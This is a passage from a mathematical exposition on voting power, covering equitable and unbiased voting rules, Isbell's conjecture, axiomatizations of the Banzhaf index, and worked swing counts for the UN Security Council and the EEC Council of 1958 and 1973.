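In a large electorate, √n voters are a tiny share of the total but still many people. Bartholdi and colleagues mention a presidential election with 140 million voters, where √n is nearly 12,000.

They also study a stricter condition. A rule is k-equitable if relabelling symmetries can carry any ordered list of k voters to any other. The three-by-three rule is not 2-equitable. Voters 1 and 2 share a group but voters 1 and 4 do not, so no relabelling symmetry can carry the first pair to the second.

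For almost all sizes of body, simple majority is the only neutral, positively responsive rule that is even 2-equitable. "Almost all" means that the share of sizes with another such rule tends to zero as the sizes grow. At every size, simple majority is the only such rule that is 6-equitable, and above 24 voters it is the only one that is 4-equitable. The proofs rely on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that took thousands of papers to prove. Harper (2026), in *Permutation groups, derangements and connections*, reports the October 2026 announcement of a complete computer-checked proof of the classification.

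In the simplest rule for the exceptional sizes, seven voters have seven winning trios, 124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672 and 713, and a coalition wins if it contains one of them. Every pair of voters belongs to exactly one trio, and any two trios share exactly one voter. Any pair can be taken to any other pair by a relabelling of the voters that preserves the rule, yet three of the seven voters can win. Bartholdi and colleagues use geometry over finite number systems to build similar rules for arbitrarily large bodies of n voters, with winning coalitions of about √n voters.

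### Equal power without equal roles

A rule is unbiased exactly when all voters have the same number of swings of every size. If everyone independently votes yes with probability p, a particular set of k other voters is the set of yes voters with probability p^k(1-p)^(n-1-k). A voter's chance of being decisive is the sum of these terms over all the voter's swings. Dividing the sum by (1-p)^(n-1) gives a polynomial in p/(1-p) whose coefficients are the numbers of swings of each size. Two polynomials that agree for every p have the same coefficients, so voters have equal chances of being decisive for every p exactly when their swing counts match at every size.

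Equitable rules pass this test, but so do some rules whose voters have different roles. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, give an example with nine voters and nine groups of four: 1234, 4569, 3789, 1457, 2568, 3679, 1259, 2678 and 1348. If all members of a group agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. Any two groups overlap, so they can't force opposite results. The rule differs from simple majority only when one group votes one way and the other five voters all vote the other way. Each voter belongs to four groups, so all voters have the same number of swings of every size.

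Voters 1 and 2 still have different roles. Voter 1's four groups form six pairs, and only one of these pairs has exactly one voter in common, compared with three pairs among voter 2's groups. A symmetry that relabels the voters would preserve the sizes of these overlaps, so no symmetry can map voter 1 to voter 2.

In Bhatnagar's example with eleven voters, the only relabelling that preserves the rule leaves everyone in place. The voters form a network in which each has four neighbours, and any two voters either are neighbours or have a neighbour in common. If a voter and all four neighbours agree, they win, and otherwise the majority decides. Each voter belongs to five of these groups of five, so the rule is unbiased. Bhatnagar also proved that completely asymmetric, unbiased rules exist for every sufficiently large odd number of voters. The lower limit of √n still applies to them, because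 the counting proof needs only that each voter belongs to the same number of the smallest winning coalitions.

### Equal power through cancellation

Voters can also have the same Banzhaf index when their chances of being decisive agree only at p = 1/2. Take five voters, a to e, and suppose that a coalition wins if it contains ac, bcd, bce or bde. Like the rule with three winning pairs, this one is not neutral, since ac and bde both win and have no member in common. The swing counts are:

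| Voter | Swings with one member | With two | With three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| c | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| d | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| e | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Voters d and e are interchangeable. Voters a and b are not, although each has five swings. If c is the only other yes voter, the proposal passes with a's support but not with b's. If d and e are the only other yes voters, it passes with b's support but not with a's. For the other six sets of yes voters among c, d and e, the outcome is the same whichever of a and b also votes yes. By the identity for the difference between two swing counts, the one set that favours a and the one that favours b cancel, so the counts are equal.

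They cancel because a coin toss makes the two sets equally likely. If each voter says yes with probability p, c is the only yes voter among c, d and e with probability p(1-p)². The probability that d and e say yes and c says no is p²(1-p). The gap between a's and b's chances of being decisive is therefore

p(1-p)² - p²(1-p) = p(1-p)(1-2p)

which is zero at p = 1/2. If yes votes are rare, a has the advantage, because a needs only one ally where b needs two. At p = 0.3, a is decisive 25.4% of the time and b 17.0%. At p = 0.7, a's chance is again 25.4%, but b's is 33.8%.

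The Shapley-Shubik index is also the same for both voters, at 20%. It averages a voter's chance of being decisive over all values of p from 0 to 1, weighted equally, and a's advantage when p is below one half is as large as b's advantage when p is above it. Two voters can therefore tie on both of the main power indices and still differ in power whenever yes and no votes are not equally likely.

### Which bodies can have a fair rule

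In the five-voter rule, the cancellation equalizes only two of the voters. Dhar and colleagues asked when a neutral rule that never ties can give all n voters equal power. If n is odd, simple majority does so. If n is even, they found that a rule that gives all voters equal Banzhaf power exists unless n is 2, 4 or 8. Rules that give all voters the same Shapley-Shubik index exist unless n is a power of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on), and so do unbiased rules.

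Under a neutral rule, exactly half of the coalitions that contain half of the voters win, because each is the complement of another. An unbiased rule must divide the places in these winning coalitions equally among the voters. With four voters, three of the six pairs win, and their six places would give each voter one and a half, so an unbiased rule is impossible. With six voters, ten of the twenty trios win, and their thirty places allow five for each voter. In general, the winning half-size coalitions that include a given voter must make up a quarter of all half-size coalitions, so the total number of half-size coalitions must be divisible by 4. This is true for every even number of voters except the powers of 2.

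If the number of voters, n, is divisible by 4, a simple construction gives an unbiased rule. One voter sits in the middle and the others sit in a ring. Rotating the ring sorts the sets of n/2 - 1 ring voters into an even number of families, each containing n - 1 sets. The construction selects half of these families. A set from a selected family wins together with the middle voter, and for every other set, the remaining ring voters win instead. Any coalition of more than half the voters also wins. Exactly a quarter of all half-size coalitions then win and include the middle voter, and the ring voters share the remaining places in the winning half-size coalitions equally.

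With six voters, the ring has five seats, numbered 1 to 5, and voter 6 is in the middle. Under one possible rule, a trio wins if it consists of two neighbours in the ring and either voter 6 or the voter opposite them. This rule is also equitable, because exchanging 6 with 1 and 2 with 5 turns every winning trio into a winning trio, so the middle seat has the same role as a ring seat. Harper derives the same rule from arithmetic modulo 5, and it appears in the literature as "Icos".

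Dhar and colleagues rule out Shapley-Shubik fairness for powers of 2 with an argument about odd and even numbers. Let w_k be the number of winning coalitions of size k that include a given voter, and let C(n-1, k-1) be the number of all coalitions of size k that include the voter. If every voter has an index of 1/n under a neutral rule, then

the sum over k of w_k / C(n-1, k-1) = (n+1)/2

If n is a power of 2, every C(n-1, k-1) is odd. A sum of fractions with odd denominators cannot be a half-integer, but the right-hand side is one because n + 1 is odd.

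Banzhaf fairness is easier to achieve because a voter's index depends only on how many winning coalitions include the voter. A shortage at one coalition size can offset a surplus at another. With eight voters, this flexibility is still not enough. If one voter can win alone, that voter decides everything. Suppose instead the smallest winning coalition is {1, 2}. All 64 coalitions that include both voters win. Another 128 include exactly one of them and form complementary pairs, so 64 of these win. Fairness requires 32 of those to include voter 1 and 32 to include voter 2, so every voter must belong to 64 + 32 = 96 winning coalitions.

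Each winning coalition must overlap with {1, 2}, and exactly 96 coalitions include voter 3 and at least one of voters 1 and 2. All 96 must therefore win, including {1, 3}. By the same reasoning for voter 4, {2, 4} also wins, but {1, 3} and {2, 4} share no member, which is impossible under a neutral rule. A similar but longer count shows that the smallest winning coalition cannot have three members. If no coalition of three or fewer wins, the half-size argument applies, and the number of half-size coalitions, 70, is not divisible by 4.

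With 16 or more voters, differences between voters at one coalition size can be cancelled by differences at other sizes. Dhar and colleagues use a construction that Meyerowitz published in 1995 to obtain Banzhaf-fair rules for 16, 32, 64 and all larger powers of 2. These rules cannot be unbiased or give everyone the same Shapley-Shubik index, so all voters in a body can have equal Banzhaf power through cancellation alone.

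### Isbell's conjecture

Determining which bodies can have an equitable neutral rule is much harder. In *Voting Fairly*, Loeb and Conway (2000) counted 207,650,662,008 such rules for bodies with fewer than 13 voters, but bodies of some sizes have none.

A rearrangement of the voters splits them into cycles, in which each voter moves to the next one's place. If a rule is unchanged by a rearrangement whose cycles all have even length, that rearrangement carries the set containing every second voter from each cycle to its complement. Both sets then win or both lose, so the rule is not neutral. Isbell showed that an equitable neutral rule exists exactly when some group of rearrangements can carry any voter to any other and contains no rearrangement whose cycles all have even length.

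Isbell (1960), in *Homogeneous games. II*, conjectured that for every odd number b there is a threshold m(b) such that no equitable neutral rule exists for 2^a × b voters once a is at least m(b). According to Harper's survey of November 2026, the conjecture is still open.

Mathematicians know the threshold for b = 1 and b = 3. Cameron, Ellis and Raynaud (2018), in *Smallest cyclically covering subspaces of F_q^n, and lower bounds in Isbell's conjecture*, report that m(1) is 1, which excludes every power of 2, and that m(3) is 2. Six voters can therefore have an equitable neutral rule, but 12, 24 or 48 cannot, although unbiased rules exist for all of these sizes. Together with the results of Dhar and colleagues, this gives the following picture for neutral rules that never tie:

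| Number of voters | Equitable | Unbiased | Equal Shapley-Shubik index | Banzhaf-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any odd number | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6, 10, 14, 18, ... | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 12, 24, 48, ... | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 16, 32, 64, ... | no | no | no | yes |
| 2, 4, 8 | no | no | no | no |

The threshold cannot be the same for every b. A construction by Cameron and colleagues gives equitable neutral rules for four times any odd number above 3, such as 20 or 28 voters, and for 8 × 15 = 120 voters. More generally, they show that m(b) is at least d when b is 2^d - 1, so the thresholds, if they exist, grow without limit. Given the partial results in Harper's survey, b = 5 is the smallest unsettled case. Equitable neutral rules exist for 5, 10 and 20 voters, but no one has proved that they eventually stop existing as the number keeps doubling.

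## Is equal treatment assumed or derived?

Equal treatment, the condition that interchangeable voters have equal power, is a theorem if the Banzhaf index is defined as a count of swings. Game theorists often instead list conditions, called axioms, that a measure of power should meet, and prove that only one measure meets them all. Such a proof characterizes the index. Equal treatment is usually one of the axioms, but several well-known lists characterize the index without it.

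### The axioms

An index φ assigns a number φ_i(v) to each voter i under each rule v. For two rules v and w, a coalition wins under v ∨ w if it wins under at least one of them, and under v ∧ w if it wins under both. If π is a relabelling of the voters, πv is the rule v with every voter i renamed π(i).

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Interchangeable voters have equal power | φ_i(v) = φ_j(v) if i and j are interchangeable |
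| Symmetry | Voters keep their power when their names change | φ_π(i)(πv) = φ_i(v) |
| Powerless voter | A voter with no swings has no power | φ_i(v) = 0 if v(S with i) = v(S) for every S |
| Transfer | Combining two rules conserves each voter's power | φ_i(v ∨ w) + φ_i(v ∧ w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w) |
| Total | The figures add up to the swings of all voters | sum of φ_i(v) = sum over i and S of [v(S with i) - v(S)] |

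Symmetry implies equal treatment, because swapping the names of two interchangeable voters leaves the rule unchanged. Many papers call equal treatment "symmetry", so the word can mean either axiom.

Transfer means that if some losing coalitions become winning, the change in each voter's power depends only on which coalitions those are.

Pradeep Dubey's 1975 characterization of the Shapley-Shubik index requires the voters' figures to add up to 1. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Dubey and Shapley instead required them to add up to the total number of swings, and obtained total Banzhaf power.

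The unanimity rule u_T shows why the axioms leave only one possibility. Under this rule, a proposal passes when all t members of a group T support it. Voters outside T are powerless, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they share the total equally. With n voters, the total is t × 2^(n-t) swings, which gives each member an absolute index of 1/2^(t-1). If the figures had to add up to 1, each member would get 1/t instead.

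Transfer extends these values to every other rule. The rule [6; 4, 3, 2, 1] is the "or" combination of the unanimity rules for its smallest winning coalitions, AB, AC and BCD. Applying transfer repeatedly gives

φ(v) = φ(u_AB) + φ(u_AC) + φ(u_BCD) - φ(u_ABC) - φ(u_ABCD)

For voter A this is 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 - 1/4 - 1/8 = 5/8, the absolute index found by counting. Replacing 1/2^(t-1) with 1/t gives 1/2 + 1/2 + 0 - 1/3 - 1/4 = 5/12, the Shapley-Shubik index. The two indices therefore differ only in the total that a unanimous group shares.

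The requirement that voters' power adds up to 1 makes sense if the Shapley-Shubik index is read as a share in a prize. Haimanko (2017), in *The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games*, calls the requirement strongly questionable for voting power. Dubey and Shapley's replacement, which Casajus, Kohl and Näther (2013) call "Banzhaf efficiency" in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, has a different weakness because it defines the total using the swings that the axioms are meant to justify counting.

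### What happens when two voters merge

Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, replaced the total with a condition on mergers. Suppose voter j joins voter i, and the two vote as a single voter who keeps the name i. Call the new rule v_ij. The merging property, or 2-efficiency, is

φ_i(v_ij) = φ_i(v) + φ_j(v)

The absolute Banzhaf index has this property, and the proof uses the same four terms as the identity for the difference between two swing counts. For a set S of the other n-2 voters, adding the four terms instead of subtracting gives

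[v(S with i) - v(S)] + [v(S with both) - v(S with j)] + [v(S with j) - v(S)] + [v(S with both) - v(S with i)] = 2[v(S with both) - v(S)]

The bracket on the right is 1 when S is a swing for the merged voter and 0 otherwise, so over all S, i and j together have twice as many swings as the merged voter. But the merged voter belongs to a body with one member fewer, so its swings are divided by 2^(n-2) instead of 2^(n-1), which cancels the factor of 2.

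If B and C merge under [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], the rule becomes [6; 4, 5, 1]. The merged voter wins with either of the others and has an absolute index of 3/4, the sum of B's and C's earlier indices of 3/8 each. Swing counts and normalized indices do not add in this way. B and C have six swings in total before the merger, while the merged voter has three. Their combined normalized index is 1/2 before the merger, and the merged voter's is 3/5.

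The Shapley-Shubik index also lacks the property that a merged pair's index equals the sum of its members' indices. Under simple majority with three voters, each has an index of 1/3, but two who merge decide everything and have an index of 1, not 2/3. A merger can also reduce the pair's total, which falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if all three voters must agree. For the absolute Banzhaf index, the sum equals the merged pair's index in both cases: 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 under majority and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 under unanimity.

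Lehrer also showed that, once the power of every voter under every two-voter rule is known, the merging property determines it under all larger rules. Take three voters i, j and k in a larger body, and let p_ij be the power of i and j after they merge. The property gives three equations, φ_i + φ_j = p_ij and the same for the other two pairs, and their solution is

φ_i = (p_ij + p_ik - p_jk)/2

Under [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], merging A with either B or C creates a voter who decides alone, so p_AB and p_AC are both 1, while p_BC is 3/4. The formula gives A an index of (1 + 1 - 3/4)/2 = 5/8. Each merger reduces the number of voters by one, so repeating the step eventually leaves two voters.

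### Casajus's derivation of equal treatment

Lehrer's characterization for voting rules uses transfer, symmetry, a dummy player axiom and the weaker condition that merging two voters never reduces their total power. In this literature, a dummy player is one who adds the same amount to every coalition. Under a voting rule, such a player is either a powerless voter, whose power the axiom sets at 0, or a voter who decides alone, whose power it sets at 1.

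In *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, Nowak (1997) assumed the full merging property, the dummy player axiom, equal treatment, and an axiom that a player's value depends only on what the player adds to each coalition. The proof uses equal treatment in only one step. When two members of a unanimous group merge, the merging property gives the sum of their powers but not each member's share, so Nowak used equal treatment to divide the sum in half.

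*Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus 2010) showed that the equal split follows from the other axioms. Suppose voters 1 and 2 must both agree. Merging them creates a voter who decides alone, so their powers add up to 1. This alone would allow powers of 0.6 and 0.4. Now add voter 3, require all three to agree, and let x1, x2 and x3 be their unknown powers under this rule.

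If 3 joins 1, what remains is a rule under which voters 1 and 2 must both agree, and voter 1 has x1 + x3. If 3 joins 2 instead, the same rule remains, and voter 2 has x2 + x3. Their powers under that rule add up to 1, so

x1 + x2 + 2x3 = 1

Letting voter 2 or voter 1 be the one who joins gives

x1 + 2x2 + x3 = 1 and 2x1 + x2 + x3 = 1

The only solution is x1 = x2 = x3 = 1/4. Voters 1 and 2 therefore each have 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 when only the two of them must agree.

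The same equations hold if a single yes vote can pass a proposal, so with two voters each again has 1/2. Under the remaining two-voter rules, one voter decides alone, and the dummy player axiom covers these. Lehrer's result then extends the Banzhaf figures to rules of every size. The merging property and the dummy player axiom are enough without Nowak's other two axioms.

Suppose an index gives the lower-numbered voter 0.6 and the other 0.4 whenever two voters must agree. Now let voters 1 and 3 merge under three-voter unanimity. If the merged voter keeps the name 1, it has 0.6, because its partner is voter 2. If it keeps the name 3, it has 0.4. The contradiction is that both figures must equal x1 + x3, the combined power of voters 1 and 3 before the merger.

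Casajus proved more generally that the merging property alone implies full symmetry. When a powerless newcomer, K, joins a body and merges with voter i, calling the merged voter i gives back the original rule, and calling it K gives the same rule with K in i's seat. Under either name, the merged voter's power is the sum of the powers i and K had before merging, so K has the same power in i's seat as i had. Casajus showed that the other voters' powers do not change either. One can therefore replace all the names one by one, so no voter's power depends on who holds which seat.

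Lehrer's weaker merger condition requires a longer argument. For two voters, transfer implies that voter 1's power when both must agree plus voter 1's power when either is enough equals 1, the sum of the power of a voter who decides alone (1) and that of a powerless voter (0). The same is true of voter 2, so the four figures total 2. Under each rule, merging the two voters creates one voter with power 1. Since a merger cannot reduce their combined power, the pair has at most 1 beforehand, and must have exactly 1 under each rule for the total to be 2. Casajus used further inequalities of this kind to derive the same three equations, so symmetry is superfluous in Lehrer's list too.

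The short list of axioms depends on excluding rules under which extra support can defeat a proposal. If such rules are allowed, an index that equals the Banzhaf index whenever a unanimous yes passes, and gives everyone zero otherwise, also satisfies the merging property and the dummy player axiom. Casajus also had to withdraw a claim from an earlier paper that no axiom in a similar list was redundant.

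### Mergers in a body of fixed size

The argument about newcomers compares bodies with different numbers of voters. In *Collusion properties of values*, Hans Haller (1994) kept the number fixed by using proxy agreements, in which one voter casts another's vote and the other stays in the body without power. Such an agreement never changes the sum of the two voters' Banzhaf figures, but under some weighted rules it reduces the sum of their Shapley-Shubik indices.

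*Collusion, quarrel, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus 2014) characterized the Banzhaf value by the dummy player axiom and any one of several such properties. The result fails for bodies of two voters, where a proxy agreement fixes only the sum of the two powers. Without a third voter for comparison, the axioms still allow the 0.6 and 0.4 split.

### When equal treatment and symmetry coincide

Equal treatment is in general weaker than symmetry. Consider an index that equals the Banzhaf index if one voter, Smith, has at least one swing, and the Shapley-Shubik index if Smith is powerless. This index satisfies equal treatment, since interchangeable voters always get equal figures. It is not symmetric, because the other voters' figures can change when Smith swaps seats with someone else.

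Marcin Malawski proved in *Equal treatment, symmetry and Banzhaf value axiomatizations* (2002) that the two axioms are equivalent for linear values with the dummy player property, where linear means that adding two games adds the players' values. For voting rules, transfer plays the role of linearity, and a short argument shows why it makes the axioms equivalent. Let R be a group without i and j, and suppose a coalition wins if it contains all of R and at least one of i and j. Then i and j are interchangeable. By transfer and the powerless voter axiom, i's power is i's power under unanimity of R and i, minus i's power under unanimity of R, i and j. The same holds for j, with i and j swapped.

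Equal treatment makes the two powers equal and the subtracted figures equal, so i has as much power under unanimity of R and i as j has under unanimity of R and j. Replacing members one at a time shows that a member's power under unanimity can depend only on the size of the group, not on who is in it. By transfer, power doesn't depend on who the members are under any other rule either. The index that depends on Smith is not a counterexample because it violates transfer.

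Malawski also found that some of these characterizations work with conditions even weaker than equal treatment.

### Characterizations without mergers

It is also possible to avoid assuming symmetry without the merging property. *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2014) combines the dummy player axiom with the condition that a player's value stays the same when some worth moves from one of the player's coalitions to another. Here a coalition's worth can be any number, not only 0 or 1.

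Under [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], D adds 1 to the coalition BC and nothing to the other seven sets of voters drawn from A, B and C. Under the axiom, we can move worth between D's coalitions without changing D's value, until D adds 1/8 to each of the eight. D is then a dummy player, so D's value is 1/8. Interchangeable voters get equal values because their contributions have the same sum. But the axiom treats contributions to small and large coalitions as equivalent, which distinguishes the Banzhaf index from the Shapley-Shubik index.

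*Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (Dubey, Einy and Haimanko, 2005) shows that three axioms determine the Banzhaf index without assuming symmetry. The first is transfer. The second requires that no voter has negative power and at least one has positive power. The third, composition, sets a voter's power in a two-tier rule equal to the voter's power within the group times the power of the group's delegate in the council. In the nine-voter majority of majorities, this gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

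Some later sets of axioms weaken the merger or composition axiom but keep symmetry. Haimanko's *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index* requires only that the total power of any pair equal the power of a single player in some game, not necessarily the merged game. Its other axioms are transfer, positivity, dummy player, and symmetry or equal treatment. *Composition independence in compound games* assumes that a voter's power does not depend on the voting rules of other constituencies, and also includes symmetry.

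### How much the derivation justifies

By Casajus's theorem, equal treatment follows from how the Banzhaf index handles mergers, so anyone who accepts the merging property must also accept equal treatment. The theorem is less convincing as a reason to believe in equal treatment. The merging property is the stronger condition, since the Shapley-Shubik index treats interchangeable voters equally but fails it. The property also assumes much of the symmetry, because it requires a merged voter's power to be the same under either partner's name. Someone who thought that a voter's name should matter would have no reason to accept that requirement.

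The merging property needs a separate defence, and *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) gives a reason for caution. Absolute indices are probabilities of events that can happen together. Two voters can both be decisive in the same vote, so the sum of their indices is not their joint influence when they act separately. The index satisfies the equation, but it is not obvious that a measure of influence should.

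Felsenthal and Machover hold that axioms add no justification to the Banzhaf measure, because the probability model already justifies it. They regard the Shapley-Shubik index's story about voters joining in random order as a mere representation, and they think the only plausible support for that index is the appeal of its axioms.

If this view of the Banzhaf measure is right, the fact that the symmetry axiom is redundant matters for axiomatic theory but not for the case for using the index. Equal treatment then rests on the assumption that every voter votes as if tossing a fair coin. That assumption also treats all voters alike, but it is easier to examine than the merging property because one can ask directly whether real voters behave that way.

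## Counting swings by type of voter

Applying the Banzhaf index means counting swings, and the obvious way to count them is to list every coalition. The number of coalitions doubles with each additional voter. The 15 members of the UN Security Council form 32,768 coalitions, and the 51 voting blocs of the US Electoral College form about 2.25 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion coalitions a second would take 26 days for the Electoral College and about 10^40 years for the 188 countries that belonged to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2016.

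Counting interchangeable voters together can shorten the list of coalitions. For a small body with a few types of voter, the arithmetic then fits on a page. Grouping helps much less in a body like the IMF, where almost every member has a different number of votes.

### Why exact counting is hard in general

No known method counts swings quickly under every weighted rule, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem is #P-complete. Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, credit this result to Prasad and Kelly. The class #P consists of problems of counting the solutions to a puzzle, where any proposed solution can be checked quickly. A problem in this class is #P-complete if a quick method for it would give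 a quick method for all the others.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, Matsui and Matsui trace the difficulty to the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. They turn this problem into a voting rule by making each number a voter's weight, adding one more voter with a single vote, and setting the quota just above half of the total.

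The list 5, 4, 3, 2 adds up to 14 and gives the rule [8; 5, 4, 3, 2, 1]. The voter with one vote has a swing exactly when the other yes votes total 7, which is half of 14. This happens when the yes voters are those with 5 and 2 votes or those with 4 and 3, so the voter with one vote has two swings. The list 5, 4, 3 gives [7; 5, 4, 3, 1]. No set of the first three voters totals 6, so the voter with one vote is powerless. A fast test for powerless voters would therefore also determine whether any given list can be split into two parts with equal totals, which is one of the standard hard problems.

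Recognising types is just as hard. Let M be the sum of the list, and replace the single-vote voter with two voters who have M + 1 and M votes. With the quota again just above half, these two voters are interchangeable exactly when the list has no equal split. Matsui and Matsui also give a condition that is easy to check. All the voters in a body are interchangeable if, for some number k, the k lightest voters reach the quota and the k - 1 heaviest do not.

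These results concern weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a simple recursion counts the swings quickly. Equal weights are also easy to spot, and they are enough to make two voters interchangeable. Many real bodies have only a few different weights.

### The formula

Suppose the voters fall into t types with n1, n2, ..., nt members. If two coalitions contain the same number of voters of each type, swapping interchangeable voters one at a time turns the first into the second. No swap changes the result, so both coalitions win or both lose. *A note on simple games with two equivalence classes of players* (Kurz and Samaniego, 2021) uses this fact to describe a rule by lists of numbers instead of lists of names. A coalition's profile (k1, k2, ..., kt) is the number of voters of each type it contains.

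The number of members from type 1 can be anything from 0 to n1, which gives n1 + 1 possibilities, and the same holds for the other types. The number of profiles is therefore

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ... (nt + 1)

Let W(k1, ..., kt) be 1 if coalitions with that profile win and 0 if they lose, and let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k members out of n. To count the swings of a voter of type 1, look at the profiles that the other voters can form. They include only n1 - 1 members of type 1, so a profile (k1, ..., kt) of the others stands for C(n1-1, k1) × C(n2, k2) × ... × C(nt, kt) different sets. The voter's swings are

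the sum over all profiles of C(n1-1, k1) × C(n2, k2) × ... × C(nt, kt) × [W(k1+1, k2, ..., kt) - W(k1, k2, ..., kt)]

The bracket is 1 if the voter turns that profile from losing to winning and 0 otherwise. All members of a type have the same number of swings, so one calculation per type is enough.

In the rule [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], B and C are the same type, while A and D each form their own, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 profiles instead of 16 coalitions. A has a swing if exactly one of B and C votes yes, whatever D does, which gives C(2, 1) × 2 = 4 sets. A also has a swing if B and C both vote yes and D votes no, which gives one more. The total is 5, as before.

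Each group in the formula only has to contain voters who are interchangeable with one another, not every voter of a type. One can therefore always group voters by weight without knowing the types, but the calculation is longer. Under the Nassau County rule [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2], grouping by weight gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 profiles, while grouping by the true types, three large members and three powerless ones, gives 16.

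### The UN Security Council

If abstention is ignored, the Security Council has two types of voter, five permanent members and ten elected ones. There are 6 × 11 = 66 profiles, compared with 32,768 coalitions. A profile wins if it includes all five permanent members and at least four elected members.

A permanent member has a swing when the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. The elected members can vote in 1,024 ways, of which 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 have fewer than four yes votes, so a permanent member has 1,024 - 176 = 848 swings.

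An elected member has a swing only if all five permanent members vote yes and exactly three of the other nine elected members do. There are C(9, 3) = 84 such sets.

The identity for the difference between two swing counts provides a check. A set S of the other 13 members wins with the permanent member but not with the elected one if it contains the other four permanent members and at least four of the other nine elected members. There are 382 such sets, and no set wins only with the elected member. The identity therefore gives a difference of 2 × 382 = 764, which matches 848 - 84.

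Dividing by 2^14 gives a permanent member an absolute index of 5.2% and an elected member 0.51%. The total number of swings is 5,080, so the normalized indices are 16.7% and 1.65%. On either index, a permanent member has about ten times the power of an elected one. Rushdi and Rushdi call the elected members "almost dummies", since together they have 840 swings, slightly fewer than one permanent member has. The absolute indices are low for everyone because only 848 of the 32,768 coalitions can pass a proposal.

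### The Council of the European Economic Community, 1958 and 1973

The European Economic Community (EEC) had six members in 1958. France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so the rule is [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. The three types of voter give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 profiles, compared with 64 coalitions.

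France has a swing if the other yes votes total between 8 and 11. The following profiles meet this condition:

| Germany and Italy | Belgium and the Netherlands | Luxembourg | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | neither | yes or no | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |
| both | one | yes or no | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| one | both | yes or no | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |

France, Germany and Italy therefore have 10 swings each. Belgium has a swing when the other states' yes votes total 10 or 11, which happens only if the Netherlands and exactly two of the large states vote yes. There are three such pairs of large states, and Luxembourg can vote either way, so Belgium has 3 × 2 = 6 swings, as does the Netherlands.

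Luxembourg has a swing only if the other states voting yes have exactly 11 votes between them. Each of those states has an even number of votes, so Luxembourg has no swings. Each large state has 10 swings, and Belgium and the Netherlands have 6 each. The absolute indices are 31.25% for each large state, 18.75% each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg. The normalized indices are 5/21 (about 24%), 3/21 (about 14%) and zero.

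When the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the Council adopted the rule [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2]. The four large states had 10 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 5 each, Denmark and Ireland 3 each, and Luxembourg 2. The types have four, two, two and one members, so there are 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 profiles instead of 512 coalitions.

The five smaller states have 18 votes in total, so a proposal supported by only two large states gets at most 38 votes and fails. With three large states in favor, it needs 11 votes from the smaller states, and with all four, it needs one. Of the 32 sets of smaller states, 11 have at least 11 votes, 20 have between 1 and 10, and the empty set has none.

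A large state can have a swing in two ways. If the other three large states vote yes, the smaller states must cast between 1 and 10 yes votes in total, which gives 20 swings. If exactly two of the other three vote yes, which can happen in three ways, the smaller states must cast at least 11 yes votes, which gives another 3 × 11 = 33 swings. The total is 53.

Each smaller state has one swing when the four large states vote yes and everyone else votes no. Its other swings occur when exactly three large states vote yes and its votes bring the smaller states' yes votes to at least 11. For this, Luxembourg needs the other smaller states voting yes to have 9 or 10 votes in total. Only Belgium and the Netherlands together meet this condition, so Luxembourg has 4 × 1 + 1 = 5 swings. For Denmark, five sets of the other smaller states have between 8 and 10 votes, and for Belgium, seven have between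 6 and 10.

| State | Votes | Swings | Absolute index | Normalized index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, UK | 10 | 20 + 33 = 53 | 20.7% | 16.7% |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 5 | 4 × 7 + 1 = 29 | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| Denmark, Ireland | 3 | 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 4 × 1 + 1 = 5 | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Luxembourg therefore gained power even though its share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%.

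### The Boolean-derivative method

Rushdi and Rushdi obtain the figures for both councils with the algebra that engineers use for digital circuits. Each vote is a variable that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the voting rule is a function f that equals 1 when the proposal passes. The derivative of f with respect to a voter X compares the result when X votes no with the result when X votes yes:

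∂f/∂X = f(X = 0) ⊕ f(X = 1)

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two sides is 1. The derivative is therefore 1 exactly when X decides the outcome, and the voter's total Banzhaf power is the number of combinations of the other votes that make it 1.

In 1958, the smallest winning coalitions were France, Germany and Italy together, or any two of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. Rushdi and Rushdi first rewrite this rule so that its parts never overlap. Let E_k be 1 if exactly k of the voters in the brackets after it vote yes, and let BN be 1 if Belgium and the Netherlands both do. Then

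f = E_3(F, G, I) ⊕ E_2(F, G, I) × BN

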